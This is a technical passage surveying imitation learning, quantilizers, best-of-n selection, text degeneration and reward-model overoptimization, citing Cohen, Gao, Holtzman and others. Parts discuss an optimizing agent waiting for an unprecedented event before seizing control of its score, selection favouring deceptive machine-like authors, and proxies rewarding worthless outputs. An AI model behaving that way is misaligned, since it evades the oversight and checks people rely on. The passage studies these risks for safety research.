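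The game ends when Eva can't tell Hugh and Arthur apart, when Hugh can't do the task while passing for Arthur, or when Arthur can't pass for Hugh. Eva must be able to tell success from failure. Then Arthur can pass for Hugh only by succeeding, since Hugh always succeeds. Arthur can therefore learn a task only if he and Hugh can both do it in ways that Eva can't distinguish. Arbital calls this the "intersection" of their abilities, and it may be much weaker than either player. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, the intersection includes no way to move.

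The safety argument is that Arthur tries only to win the game, not to achieve anything in the outside world, and Hugh alone decides how to do the task. Hugh is very unlikely to do anything catastrophic, so Eva can treat a catastrophic plan as a sign that Arthur made it. Users could reject any action that Eva thinks is probably Arthur's.

That check amounts to a selector that scores human-likeness instead of quality. In the junk example, a good enough Eva would rank all the junk last, so selection would remove it. But Eva can only penalize differences she can detect. The method also takes a lot of human labor, and Hugh must understand Eva's judgments well enough to adapt to them. A critic in the online discussion thought the result was no better than plain imitation. It might even combine the disadvantages of imitation with those of approval-directed agents, which choose the actions they expect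 a human to approve of.

A Sudoku example shows why some such help may be necessary. Suppose a person and an AI can both solve a Sudoku, but the AI can't solve it the way a person would. If the AI imitates the person's way of filling in the grid, it will usually get the puzzle wrong. A quantilizer that uses this imitation as its base distribution will usually get it wrong too, unless $q$ is tiny. If one attempt in a million is correct, picking the best of 1,000 attempts finds a solution only 0.1% of the time.

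If an imitator has a one-in-a-million chance of solving a Sudoku on each try, drawing a million samples would find a solution 63% of the time. Drawing that many samples is harmless for a Sudoku, because anyone can check a finished grid, but it is a problem for tasks with less reliable checks. The worse the imitator is at a task, the more samples its users need, which weakens the limit on how much selection can amplify its errors.

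Another option is to loosen the limit itself. Rényi divergences are a family of measures with KL divergence at one end and the logarithm of the largest probability ratio at the other. A penalty based on the largest ratio leads to a quantilizer. Penalties based on measures between the two ends let the AI find the solution more easily, but they allow larger ratios for some ways of filling in the grid, so they give less assurance that the AI is working as a person would.

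### Authors who do not exist

A language model learns from many authors, and each sample might imitate a different one. Another worry from online discussions of quantilizers is that heavy selection among samples will favor imagined authors more capable than anyone alive. For example, a user might ask for a solution to a hard biology problem, as written by a good and capable biologist. A few samples will imitate people who might exist, but the best of a great many may imitate a biologist of impossible ability, or a machine pretending to be a biologist.

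The table gives a made-up example of how this could happen. For each kind of author, it lists the chance that the model writes as one and the chance that the resulting answer solves the problem.

| Imagined author | Share of all samples | Chance of solving the problem | Share of correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary biologist | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 40% |
| Brilliant biologist | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 40% |
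| Deceptive machine | 0.0001% | 1 in 2 | 20% |

Suppose the model writes as a machine rather than a human in one of every million samples, but those samples include a fifth of the correct solutions. Suppose also that a user needs about 400,000 samples on average to find a correct solution. That solution would have a one-in-five chance of being the machine's, so selection would have made machine writing about 200,000 times as likely. Even if every solution the selector accepts is correct, the machine's solution might also contain something harmful that the selector doesn't check for.

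This argument assumes the model can write as a machine that is better at biology than any real person. The model has read many stories about such machines, but people wrote them, and knowing how a brilliant machine would talk is not enough to solve the problems it could solve. If the machine's chance of success were as low as an ordinary biologist's, it would write only about one in two million of the correct solutions, so selection would make it rarer. A skeptic in the same discussion expected the safety of the base distribution to matter more than the tradeoff between selection and safety. On this view, quantilizers are only supposed to be safer than methods that search without any human model.

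### After an event with no precedent

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* argues more precisely that even an ideal imitator leaves room for inhuman behavior. Cohen and colleagues study a reinforcement learning agent that maximizes a score while a limit on KL divergence keeps it close to an imitator. They first note that KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, which for ordinary distances ensures that two points near a third are also near each other.

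An agent can be close to an imitator, and the imitator close to people in the sense that training ensures, without the agent being close to people. In the shop example, an agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, and the clerks' divergence from the imitator is very small. But the agent's divergence from the clerks is infinite, because it sometimes writes the rash reply, which the clerks never write.

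Their main theorem is about a Bayesian imitator, which considers every program that might describe how the demonstrator chooses actions. A program that is $\ell$ bits long starts with weight $2^{-\ell}$, so simpler explanations get more weight. The imitator then multiplies each program's weight by the probability that program assigned to the demonstrator's recorded actions, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Its prediction is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions. This method, called Solomonoff induction, cannot be computed exactly, but it is a standard model of ideal prediction.

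Now suppose an event $E$ happens for the first time, such as the shop's first order from Greenland. The theorem concerns policies that get nearly the highest possible score from then on. It shows that at least one of them has a KL divergence from the imitator of less than $\Delta \ln 2$ nats, where

$$\Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(c) + d.$$

Here $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies a given object, and $U$ is the score. The target score multiplied by the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far is $c$, and $d$ is a constant that accounts for the code that searches for a policy. The paper states a somewhat looser limit, in which $\Delta$ is divided by $\log 2$, but its proof gives this one.

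The proof adds an exception to any program that describes the clerks. The new program behaves like the old one until an order from Greenland arrives, then searches for a high-scoring policy and follows it. The exception takes about $\Delta$ extra bits, so the new program starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the old one's weight. No order has come from Greenland before, so both programs have made identical predictions about every recorded action, and the ratio of their weights hasn't changed.

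Adding the same exception to every program produces altered programs that all follow the same high-scoring policy after the order arrives. Together these have at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight, so if the policy gives a sequence of later actions probability $\pi(a)$, the imitator gives it at least $2^{-\Delta}\pi(a)$. The limit on KL divergence follows because no sequence is more than $2^{\Delta}$ times as likely under the policy as under the imitator.

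This limit does not depend on how safe the clerks are or how long the agent will act. If seizing control of the score earns the highest score, the imitator still assigns that behavior some probability, even if no clerk would ever do it. The agent can behave normally until something unprecedented happens, without adding any KL divergence, and then use all the divergence it is allowed.

More training data helps surprisingly little. It can only rule out exceptions for events that have already happened, so later exceptions need more complicated events. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses events of the form "it is now step $T$". Some very large numbers, such as a one followed by a billion zeros, have very short descriptions, so a fairly simple step always lies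 ahead. That step might be extremely far away, so the result doesn't show that simple unprecedented events will happen soon. As evidence that they will, Cohen and colleagues cite self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem also weakens an earlier defense of imitation. The proposer of the household scheme had argued that the record would quickly refute any hypothesis that people are extremely powerful planners with some inhuman goal, because people in the record don't take over the world. This argument works against the hypothesis that they have always planned that way, but not against the hypothesis that they start only after the first order from Greenland. The latter may have very little weight, though, so the theorem is compatible with Cohen and Hutter's view that imitation without further optimization is probably safe.

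### Why best-of-n is harder to exploit

The theorem applies to an agent with a limit on KL divergence, which can adopt an unlikely policy with little KL divergence. Best-of-n must sample the policy to find it. The table compares how much KL divergence and how many samples are enough if the imitator gives the high-scoring policy a weight of exactly $2^{-\Delta}$ and the selector ranks its behavior highest.

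| Extra bits $\Delta$ | Weight under the imitator | KL allowance to follow it every time | Samples for a 63% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 6.9 nats | about 1,000 |
| 20 | 1 in a million | 13.9 nats | about 1 million |
| 100 | $8 \times 10^{-31}$ | 69 nats | $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ |
| 300 | $5 \times 10^{-91}$ | 208 nats | $2 \times 10^{90}$ |

Each additional bit adds a fixed amount to the KL allowance but doubles the number of samples required. The junk example corresponds to about 10 bits. Describing an event, a score and a search for a good policy would probably take hundreds of bits, which would require more samples than anyone could draw. The theorem is therefore a strong argument against relying on KL limits but a weak one against best-of-n.

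Selecting at every step could make up some of the difference. Choosing among ten samples at each of thirty steps can multiply a sequence's probability by up to $10^{30}$, nearly enough for a 100-bit exception. But the selector would have to favor the plan's early steps before they had produced any benefit. A selector that estimates long-term success might do this, while one that scores each letter for politeness probably wouldn't, unless the early steps happened to be polite.

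The other difference is that real imitators are neural networks, which might give inhuman behavior much more or much less probability than an ideal Bayesian would. The theorem doesn't determine which. Cohen and colleagues call their use of this unrealistic algorithm the main limitation of their negative results, though they did find that a Mixtral language model tended not to rule out simple behavior. For best-of-n, the important unknown is how much probability a real model gives to harmful behavior that its selector would rank highly.

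Cohen and colleagues show that limiting total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability that two policies assign to any event, is worse than limiting KL divergence. An agent allowed a distance of 1% could move that much probability from its lowest-scoring acts to its highest-scoring one. Even with a perfect copy of the demonstrator, this could raise an act's probability from one in a trillion to about 1%.

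### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues recommend the imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, which underestimates the probability of every action and, with the remaining probability, asks the demonstrator for help. It considers a set of leading hypotheses about the demonstrator. A hypothesis belongs to the set if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all likelier hypotheses. The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the set gives it.

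Suppose three hypotheses about the shop's clerks are in the set.

| | Ordinary | Careful | Rash | Ask a clerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 91% | 9% | 0% | – |
| Hypothesis B | 85% | 14% | 1% | – |
| Hypothesis C | 90% | 8% | 2% | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | 85% | 8% | 0% | 7% |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator would average the hypotheses and, if they had equal weight, write a rash reply about 1% of the time. The pessimistic imitator never does, because hypothesis A gives that reply a probability of zero. The more the hypotheses disagree, the more often the pessimistic imitator asks a clerk.

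If the true description of the clerks is in the set, none of the imitator's probabilities can be higher than the clerks' own. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true description stays in the set forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$, where $w$ is its initial weight. With $w = 10\%$ and $\alpha = 0.1\%$, that probability is at least 99%.

Selection inherits this protection. Let $B$ be a class of bad outputs, $Q(B)$ the chance that one sample from the imitator is in $B$ and needed no help, and $P(B)$ the chance that the demonstrator produces an output in $B$. The limit for best-of-n then gives

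$$P(\text{best-of-}n \text{ returns } B) \;\le\; n\,Q(B) \;\le\; n\,P(B).$$

The second step would fail for an ordinary imitator, which can give a probability of 0.1% to junk that the demonstrator would never produce. With the pessimistic imitator, the probability of junk is zero for every $n$, even if the selector ranks junk above everything else. The demonstrator's own rare bad acts can still become $n$ times as likely.

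The inequality holds only if the system counts interrupted samples among the $n$. If it discards them and draws until it has $n$ finished ones, the limit becomes $n\,P(B)/c$, where $c$ is the chance of finishing a sample without asking. For a 200-token letter with a 2% chance of asking at each token, $c$ is under 2%, and the limit is 57 times higher. The limit for junk is still zero, but the protection against the demonstrator's rare acts is much weaker.

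An imitator can ask for help without taking much of anyone's time. Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, using about half a million hypotheses about how the agent chooses. In twenty runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times per run. Around 12,000 steps in each run involved a client's request, so the imitator handled about 96% of requests alone. Clients would have quit if their recommendations clearly didn't match their tastes, and none quit.

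The proven limits are far weaker than this. Cohen and colleagues show that the cubed probabilities of asking, summed over all steps, have a finite expected total. The imitator therefore asks less and less often, although it may never stop. With two possible actions and the values of $w$ and $\alpha$ above, the proven limit on this total is about 500 billion, so the imitator could ask at every one of its first 500 billion steps and stay within the limit.

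Their theorem that unlikely events stay unlikely is equally loose when the imitator acts over many steps with the demonstrator's help. With the same values and a hundred steps, it gives a limit below 100% only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is less than about $10^{-74{,}000}$. The inequality for best-of-n doesn't have this weakness, because it covers only outputs the imitator finished alone.

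All the guarantees assume that the true description of the demonstrator is among the hypotheses, which Cohen and colleagues admit is often unrealistic. Someone must also choose $\alpha$ without knowing the true description's initial weight. If $\alpha$ is too large, the true description may drop out of the set, and if it is too small, the imitator queries the demonstrator constantly. Watching the demonstrator for a while first can help, because it usually gives the true description more weight.

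Nobody has found a practical way to build such an imitator at the scale of a language model. One could train several models and use the lowest probability any of them gives, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible. If all the models made the same mistake, none would give a low probability, and the system would not ask for help. A language model would also need someone to ask, and the millions of people who wrote its training texts are not available to answer.

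## Measurements of where text models stop resembling people

Text models depart from human writing even without an outside score to select among their samples. Text drawn at random from a model sometimes contains very unlikely words that no person would use there, while the most probable text is often blank or repetitive. Searching for the most probable text is equivalent to best-of-n with the model's own probability as the selector and no limit on n.

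### The unreliable tail

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), Holtzman, Buys and colleagues had the language model GPT-2 Large continue the openings of web pages for up to 200 tokens. They generated 5,000 passages with each of several methods and compared them with human text. Plain sampling, which draws every token from the model's full distribution, produced a passage about stranded whales that mentioned a nonexistent animal called the "umidauda". Holtzman and colleagues blame an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of low-probability tokens at each step, which together have too much probability.

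One measure is perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss per token. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses among at each step. A perfect imitator's samples would have about the same perplexity as human text.

| Method | Perplexity | Passages ending in a repeating loop |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | 12.4 | 0.3% |
| Plain sampling | 22.7 | 0.2% |
| Nucleus sampling, $p = 0.95$ | 13.1 | 0.4% |
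| Beam search, 16 candidates | 1.5 | 29% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.5 | 74% |

Nucleus sampling, also called top-p sampling, samples at each step from only the most probable tokens, keeping just enough of them for their total probability to reach $p$. These tokens, the "nucleus", usually number between one and a thousand. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, while beam search extends several of the most probable partial texts at once.

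Even a small error rate per word matters in a long text. If each word has a 0.1% chance of coming from the tail, the chance of at least one such word in 500 is

$$1 - 0.999^{500} \approx 39\%.$$

A selector that recognizes these errors can easily avoid them at this length, since ten samples will almost always include one without any. But only 0.7% of 5,000-word texts would be free of them, so ten samples would include such a text 6.5% of the time.

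This calculation optimistically assumes that one error doesn't cause others. In *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) show how one error can lead to more, using a simple model that predicts each word from the previous four. They mixed its predictions with a little probability for every word in the vocabulary. The text made sense until the model drew a word that had never followed the previous four in its training data. The model then had no data on what should come next and produced nonsense.

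### Which words belong to the support

Hewitt and colleagues propose that a neural language model's distribution is also a mixture:

$$P_{\text{model}}(x) = \lambda P^*(x) + (1-\lambda) Q(x).$$

Here $P^*$ is the true distribution of the next word, $Q$ is close to uniform over the vocabulary, and $\lambda$ is close to 1. Truncation then means trying to recover the support of $P^*$.

Top-p sampling can remove fairly likely words that people use. GPT-2 Large gives "Trump" a probability of 96% after "Donald" at the start of a document, so top-p with $p = 0.95$ removes every other continuation. Hewitt and colleagues' alternative, η-sampling, removes a word only if its probability is below both a fixed limit and a second limit, which is lower when many next words are plausible. People judged long documents generated with η-sampling more plausible than those from earlier methods.

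*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Hewitt and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under one condition, a probability threshold keeps only words that people sometimes use. The condition is that the model gives every word at least a fraction $1-\tau$ of its true probability. The words people might use then have at least $1-\tau$ of the model's total probability, which leaves at most $\tau$ for all other words. Any word to which the model gives a probability above $\tau$ must therefore be one that people sometimes use.

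This condition is very demanding. Hewitt and colleagues suggest a fixed limit of around 0.0009, or 0.09%, for η-sampling. For the proof to cover a threshold that low, the model must always give every word at least 99.91% of its true probability. If it sometimes gave a word half its true probability, the threshold would have to be 50%, which leaves at most one word to choose from. A threshold also can't remove a bad word without removing every good word to which the model gives a lower probability.

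Finlayson and colleagues' second method can sometimes show that people use a particular token. A language model calculates scores for tens of thousands of tokens from a much shorter list of numbers, so it cannot produce many distributions. If the true distribution is one of these, a well-trained model produces the best approximation it can. The method considers all the true distributions that would have led to the model's actual output. If none of them gives a certain token zero probability, people must sometimes use that token, assuming that training found the best approximation available. In pilot studies, this method did better than ordinary thresholds when sampling was close to greedy, according to both automatic measures and human raters.

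If every word of a text passes such a test, a person could have written the whole text, because a product of nonzero probabilities is not zero. But passing doesn't limit how much more often the model writes the text than people do. If each word of a 200-word text is twice as likely under the model as among people, the whole text is about $10^{60}$ times as likely.

### Larger models still drift

In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) repeated the comparison between a model's own text and human text with larger models. They tested four families of open models, with up to 72 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles, stories and programming problems. Each model received any prompt or problem and 128 tokens of human writing to continue, and produced samples of up to 1,024 tokens. They then compared the model's entropy, its average loss on its own text,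 with its loss on human text. The two would be equal for a perfect imitator.

The loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on, but the entropy of the models' own text kept rising. On articles and stories, this entropy rose about as fast in the large models as in the small ones. For the newer families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, the gap between the two measures shrank roughly in proportion to model size raised to the power $-0.13$. At that rate, shrinking the gap tenfold would take a model about 50 million times as large. On programming problems, the power was about $-0.35$, so the same reduction would take a model about 700 times as large.

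Cao and colleagues offer an explanation. Some words and ideas will appear only once in a model's training text, however large that text is. The model learns to produce them occasionally but not what should follow them. In the researchers' simplified theory, this problem shrinks very slowly when rare items are as common as in prose, and faster for code.

These results are for base models from 2024 or earlier, which had not been trained as assistants. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, lowers entropy but raises the loss on human text. The largest tuned models now have too little entropy. An assistant may therefore rarely write nonsense but still match the range of things people write less well than a base model does.

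### Searching for the most probable text

A model's most probable text is usually very unlike a typical sample. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) explains this with a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time. In 100 flips, the most probable sequence is all heads, which is about 100 billion times as likely as any particular sequence with 70 heads. But there are so many sequences with 70 heads that one of them comes up 9% of the time, while all heads practically never does. If we drew 1,000 sequences and kept the most probable, it would typically have about 84 heads, so even moderate selection by probability produces something unusual.

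Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found the most probable translation of each of 2,169 English sentences under an English–German translation model. There are too many possible translations to check them all, but adding a word to a partial translation always lowers its probability. Their program therefore started with a complete translation from beam search and abandoned any partial translation that was already less probable than the best complete one found so far.

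The most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of the sentences. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100, was 30.3 for beam search with ten candidates and 2.1 for exact search, which always finds the most probable translation. Beam search missed that translation for 57.7% of sentences, and much of its quality came from these misses. The strongest model tested still ranked the empty translation first for 25.8% of sentences.

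The cause is a bias toward short outputs. Suppose the model gives each correct word a probability of 80% and gives the empty translation a probability of 0.1%. A correct 20-word translation has probability $0.8^{20}$, or 1.2%, so it is more probable than the empty one. A correct 40-word translation has probability $0.8^{40}$, or 0.013%, so it is less probable. Stahlberg and Byrne found that the empty translation was the most probable output for almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens.

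When each translation had to be more than a quarter as long as the original, many of the most probable translations were still much too short. When the length was fixed to that of the human translation, exact search scored 37.9 on the sentences that could be tested, slightly better than beam search's 37.0. The most probable translation was therefore fine if something else determined its length.

Some of the problem came from label smoothing, a common training technique that moves some probability away from the correct word. *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (2020) estimates that this lowers the probability of each correct token by about five percentage points, which adds up over a long sentence. In *Digging Errors in NMT*, Yan, Meng and colleagues (2021) found that the empty translation came first for 64.7% of sentences with label smoothing and 34.9% without it. Adding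 machine-made translations to the training data reduced this to 0.9%. But Yan and colleagues also found that even state-of-the-art models ordered their ten most probable translations by quality about as well as chance.

### A bad winner in a good distribution

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, replied that the most probable output, which MAP decoding searches for, is a poor basis for judging a model. They trained models to translate between English and each of German, Sinhala and Nepali, and drew 1,000 random samples for each sentence. The samples matched human translations fairly well in length, choice of words and word order, while beam search's outputs were less typical. Depending on the language and the test, between 3% and 33% of sentences had at least one empty translation among their samples, and those sentences had only about 1.2 empty samples on average.

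They are right that an output this rare is weak evidence about the rest of the distribution. But it matters a lot for selection, because a selector that picks the most probable sample ranks this tail error first. If the output has a probability of one in a thousand, choosing the most probable of 1,000 samples returns it 63% of the time, just as with the junk that a selector ranked first.

Eikema and Aziz avoided the problem with a different selector, called minimum Bayes risk decoding. They drew 30 samples and kept the one most similar to the others on average. An empty translation resembles almost nothing else in the set, so it scores very low. The method did about as well as beam search overall, and better for most of the language pairs with little training data. It filters out tail errors in general, as long as most samples are good, but it would also reject an excellent translation that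 was unlike the other 29.

In some tasks, the most probable output is nearly always sensible. *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection* (Forster, Meister and Cotterell, 2021) studied models that put words into the right grammatical form, such as turning the German "Bruder" into the plural "Brüder". Across 90 languages, the empty string was never the most probable output of their Transformer model. An older type of model ranked it first 2% of the time on average, mostly in languages with little training data. In Zarma, which had only 56 training examples, the figure was 81%.

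Forster and colleagues suggest two explanations: too little training data and more than one correct answer. Their numbers fit the second well. The Transformer typically gave the empty string a probability of about one in 700, which is not especially low, but it gave its top answer about 54%. In translation, many good answers share the probability, so each may get less than the empty string.

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, show that a model's most probable output can be a bad text even if the model matches its training data perfectly. Suppose a scientific paper has $2^{100}$ equally good abstracts, and a small fraction of the training examples contain one of ten bad texts instead. If that fraction is above about $10^{-29}$, each bad text is more probable than any good one. For a sentence with only 20 good translations, the fraction would have to exceed a third.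 The empty output may therefore be the most probable one because a few people submitted blank text.

They also found that the exact most probable output of LLaMA-7B, a base model, was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 requests. For two versions trained to answer requests, the rates were 16% and 7.7%, and most of these empty outputs were for open-ended requests with many possible answers.

Selection by probability can promote a concentrated error, but it can also remove scattered ones. If a model misspells one word in ten at random, only about one in 38,000 of its 100-word stories would have no mistakes, but its most probable story would have none, because each word is more likely to be right than wrong.

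### Loops in reasoning models

Recent models still have problems with high-probability text. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of text generation methods, reports that always choosing the most probable continuation often makes the text repetitive and unnatural. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, measured this repetition in reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. They gave several open models problems from a high-school mathematics contest and counted a response as looping if it repeated the same long phrase at least 20 times.

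With greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model looped in 76% of its responses and a 32-billion-parameter one in 37%. All the reasoning models tested looped to some extent when decoding strongly favored probable tokens, but several ordinary instruction-tuned models rarely did.

When the demonstrator is also a model, it can be given the same test as its imitator. OpenThinker3-1.5B, for example, learned from the written reasoning of a larger model, QwQ-32B. The student looped in 30% of its greedy responses, while the teacher looped in only 4%, the rate an exact copy would have matched.

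Pipis and colleagues explain how imperfect learning can cause loops. Suppose the teacher takes a useful step 70% of the time and goes back to the start 30% of the time. If the student has learned only that the useful step is one of five, it gives each of them 14%. Going back still has 30%, so a student that always picks the most probable step always goes back. Small models they trained on an artificial task of this kind did get stuck in loops. Once a loop starts, each repetition also makes the next one more probable.

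Sampling more randomly mostly removes the loops, but the student's responses remain longer than the teacher's because the student still gives the useful steps too little probability. These results cover open models, so they don't establish how often the largest commercial models would loop.

### Cutting the tail before selecting

Truncation can prevent a selector from finding a tail error by removing a word that the error contains. For example, an empty translation consists of a single end marker, which is usually very improbable at the start of a sentence, so top-p sampling would normally exclude it before any selection. *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?* (2021) combines truncation and search by probability in this way. However, truncation does not remove a repeating loop, because the loop consists of highly probable words.

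The same is true of the shop's rash reply, which promises lamps for life and makes up 1% of the imitator's letters. If every such letter depends on one word with a 1% chance, top-p with $p = 0.95$ will probably remove it. But a letter might instead reach the promise through five choices that each have a 40% chance, which also gives a total probability of about 1%, and top-p would not remove any of those choices.

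Truncation also makes the remaining texts more likely, because it shifts the probability of the removed texts to them. In the earlier example of a 5% cut, only one in 28,500 of the 200-token letters remains, so each becomes 28,500 times as likely before any selection. Best-of-100 can then multiply this by up to another 100. The actual increase is usually much smaller, because the most likely words often have nearly all the probability already.

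Truncating before selection therefore restores only part of the safety argument. It protects against nonsense made of improbable words and, under Finlayson and colleagues' strict conditions, ensures that a person could have written the selected text. It doesn't stop a selector from favoring harmful text made of ordinary words, and it weakens the limit on how common such text can become.

Truncation also removes rare good outputs. Suppose the shop's fire warning, which appears in one reply in a thousand, depends on one improbable word. A selector that favored warnings would find one among 5,000 ordinary samples 99% of the time. After truncation, it would never find one, even with more samples. Human writing contains many such improbable choices. Nucleus sampling scored almost zero when Holtzman and colleagues first tried it on a test that combines quality with diversity, because it gives most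 tokens no probability. They had to mix some of the original distribution back in to get a useful score.

Cao and colleagues prove that correcting the drift in long texts is possible in principle without losing any of this variety. Their procedure adjusts each token's probability according to how uncertain the model is likely to become after choosing it. But it needs an accurate predictor of that future uncertainty, and they consider it impractical. For now, people who draw many samples to find a rare good answer have to keep at least some of the tail.

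## Experiments that select by a score

People usually choose among samples with a reward model or some other estimate of quality, and rarely by the model's own probability. Several experiments have tracked how the chosen samples change as n grows. Quality rises at first, but with an imperfect selector it often levels off or falls later.

### Summaries and answers

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback*, trained a model to imitate human-written summaries of Reddit posts. They drew several summaries of each post, kept the one with the highest score, and had people judge the result. One score was ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. When they selected by ROUGE, quality peaked with fewer samples and at a lower level than when they selected by a reward model trained on human comparisons.

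Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) used best-of-64 in *WebGPT*, a system that answers questions by searching the web. Human demonstrators answered questions using a text-based browser, and a version of GPT-3 learned to imitate their searches and answers. The imitator answered each question 64 times, and the system kept the answer that a reward model scored highest. People preferred the selected answer to a single answer from the imitator 68% of the time, and to a demonstrator's answer 56% of the time. Selection achieved this without making any answer more than 64 times as likely as it was from the imitator alone.

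A preference of 56% is little evidence of how human-like the answers are, because judges with that preference might be able to identify the selected answer every time, or never. To test human-likeness, one would have to mix selected answers with demonstrators' answers, ask judges which are which, and repeat the test with larger n. The bigger experiments that followed *WebGPT* also mostly measured quality.

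### The overoptimization curve

Human judgments are too expensive for tracking quality over a wide range of n, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a large "gold" reward model. Their imitators were GPT-3 models fine-tuned on human demonstrations of following written instructions. They used the gold model to compare pairs of an imitator's answers, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then used a proxy to pick the best of n answers and scored the winners with the gold model.

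The gold score rose with n and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the imitator, the gain over an unselected answer fits the formula

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) = \alpha\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}} - \beta\,\mathrm{KL},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the proxy. The first term is the benefit of selection, which grows more and more slowly. The second is the cost of the proxy's errors, which grows in proportion to the KL divergence. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large.

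KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, so the fall takes very many samples. The table shows this for made-up constants, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$.

| Samples | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 1.00 (the peak) |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 0 |

Ten samples give 83% of the largest possible gain, so a developer who doesn't know where the peak is would lose little by stopping early. Stopping early would also keep the limit on the probability ratio low.

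Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it accurately predicted the results of a later experiment with up to 60,000. $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxies grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, so with larger proxies, selection could go further before it stopped helping. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

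A better imitator did not delay the decline in gold scores. Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes of imitator, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gave better answers before selection and gained less from it. But the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. These results suggest that how much selection a system can undergo before its gold score falls depends mostly on the selector.

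### Why quality falls

Random errors in the proxy are not enough to explain the decline. Suppose a proxy's score is the answer's true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. Answers that score 10 points above the mean are then 5 points better than the mean on average, and answers that score 20 points above it are 10 points better. Choosing a higher-scoring answer therefore still improves quality on average, though by only half as much as the score increases.

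Gao and colleagues expect that most of the decline comes from answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy trained only on data in which longer answers are better learns to reward length, and strong selection then picks answers so long that the extra length no longer helps. In other experiments, they had seen optimized models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

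Correcting for length may not solve the problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train a model on preferences without a separate reward model. They had GPT-4 compare the trained models' answers with human-written ones. GPT-4's preference for the models' answers rose and then fell, following a curve that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning. A correction for length didn't prevent the fall and may have made it worse.

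Overoptimization can occur without any inhuman outputs. A fall in the gold score shows that the selector favors bad outputs, but those could be tail errors or the demonstrator's own rare mistakes. The gold score is only a model's estimate of what people want, so the experiment cannot detect errors that the gold model shares with the proxies.

### Coverage and the cost of more samples

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove limits on how much worse best-of-n can be than some better policy that we would like to match. The limits depend on two quantities. One is $\varepsilon$, the selector's typical error, which is the square root of its mean squared error on the imitator's ordinary samples. The other is coverage, which describes how much probability the imitator gives to the outputs we want. Huang and colleagues measure it by the average probability ratio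 between the target policy and the imitator:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{target}}\left[\frac{P_{\text{target}}(y)}{P_{\text{imitator}}(y)}\right].$$

A larger $C$ means worse coverage. If the target policy sends only careful replies, which make up 9% of the imitator's letters, and keeps them in their usual proportions, then $C$ is $1/0.09$, or about 11. If it sends only replies with the fire warning, which make up one letter in a thousand, $C$ is 1,000.

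On a quality scale from 0 to 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall of best-of-n is at most about

$$\frac{C}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}.$$

The first term reflects the risk that none of the n samples is good enough, which falls as n grows. The second term comes from the selector's errors. Selection makes no output more than n times as likely, so the selector's mean squared error is at most n times as large on selected outputs as on ordinary ones, and its root-mean-square error is at most $\sqrt{n}$ times as large.

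Suppose the typical error is 0.01. The second term is then 0.1 with 100 samples and 1, the whole scale, with 10,000. This can happen if a selector judges every output correctly except a worthless one, which it rates as perfect and which the imitator produces on average once in 10,000 samples. The selector's mean squared error is 0.0001, so its typical error is 0.01, and it would look excellent in any ordinary test. But if nothing else gets a perfect score, best-of-10,000 returns the worthless output 63% of the time.

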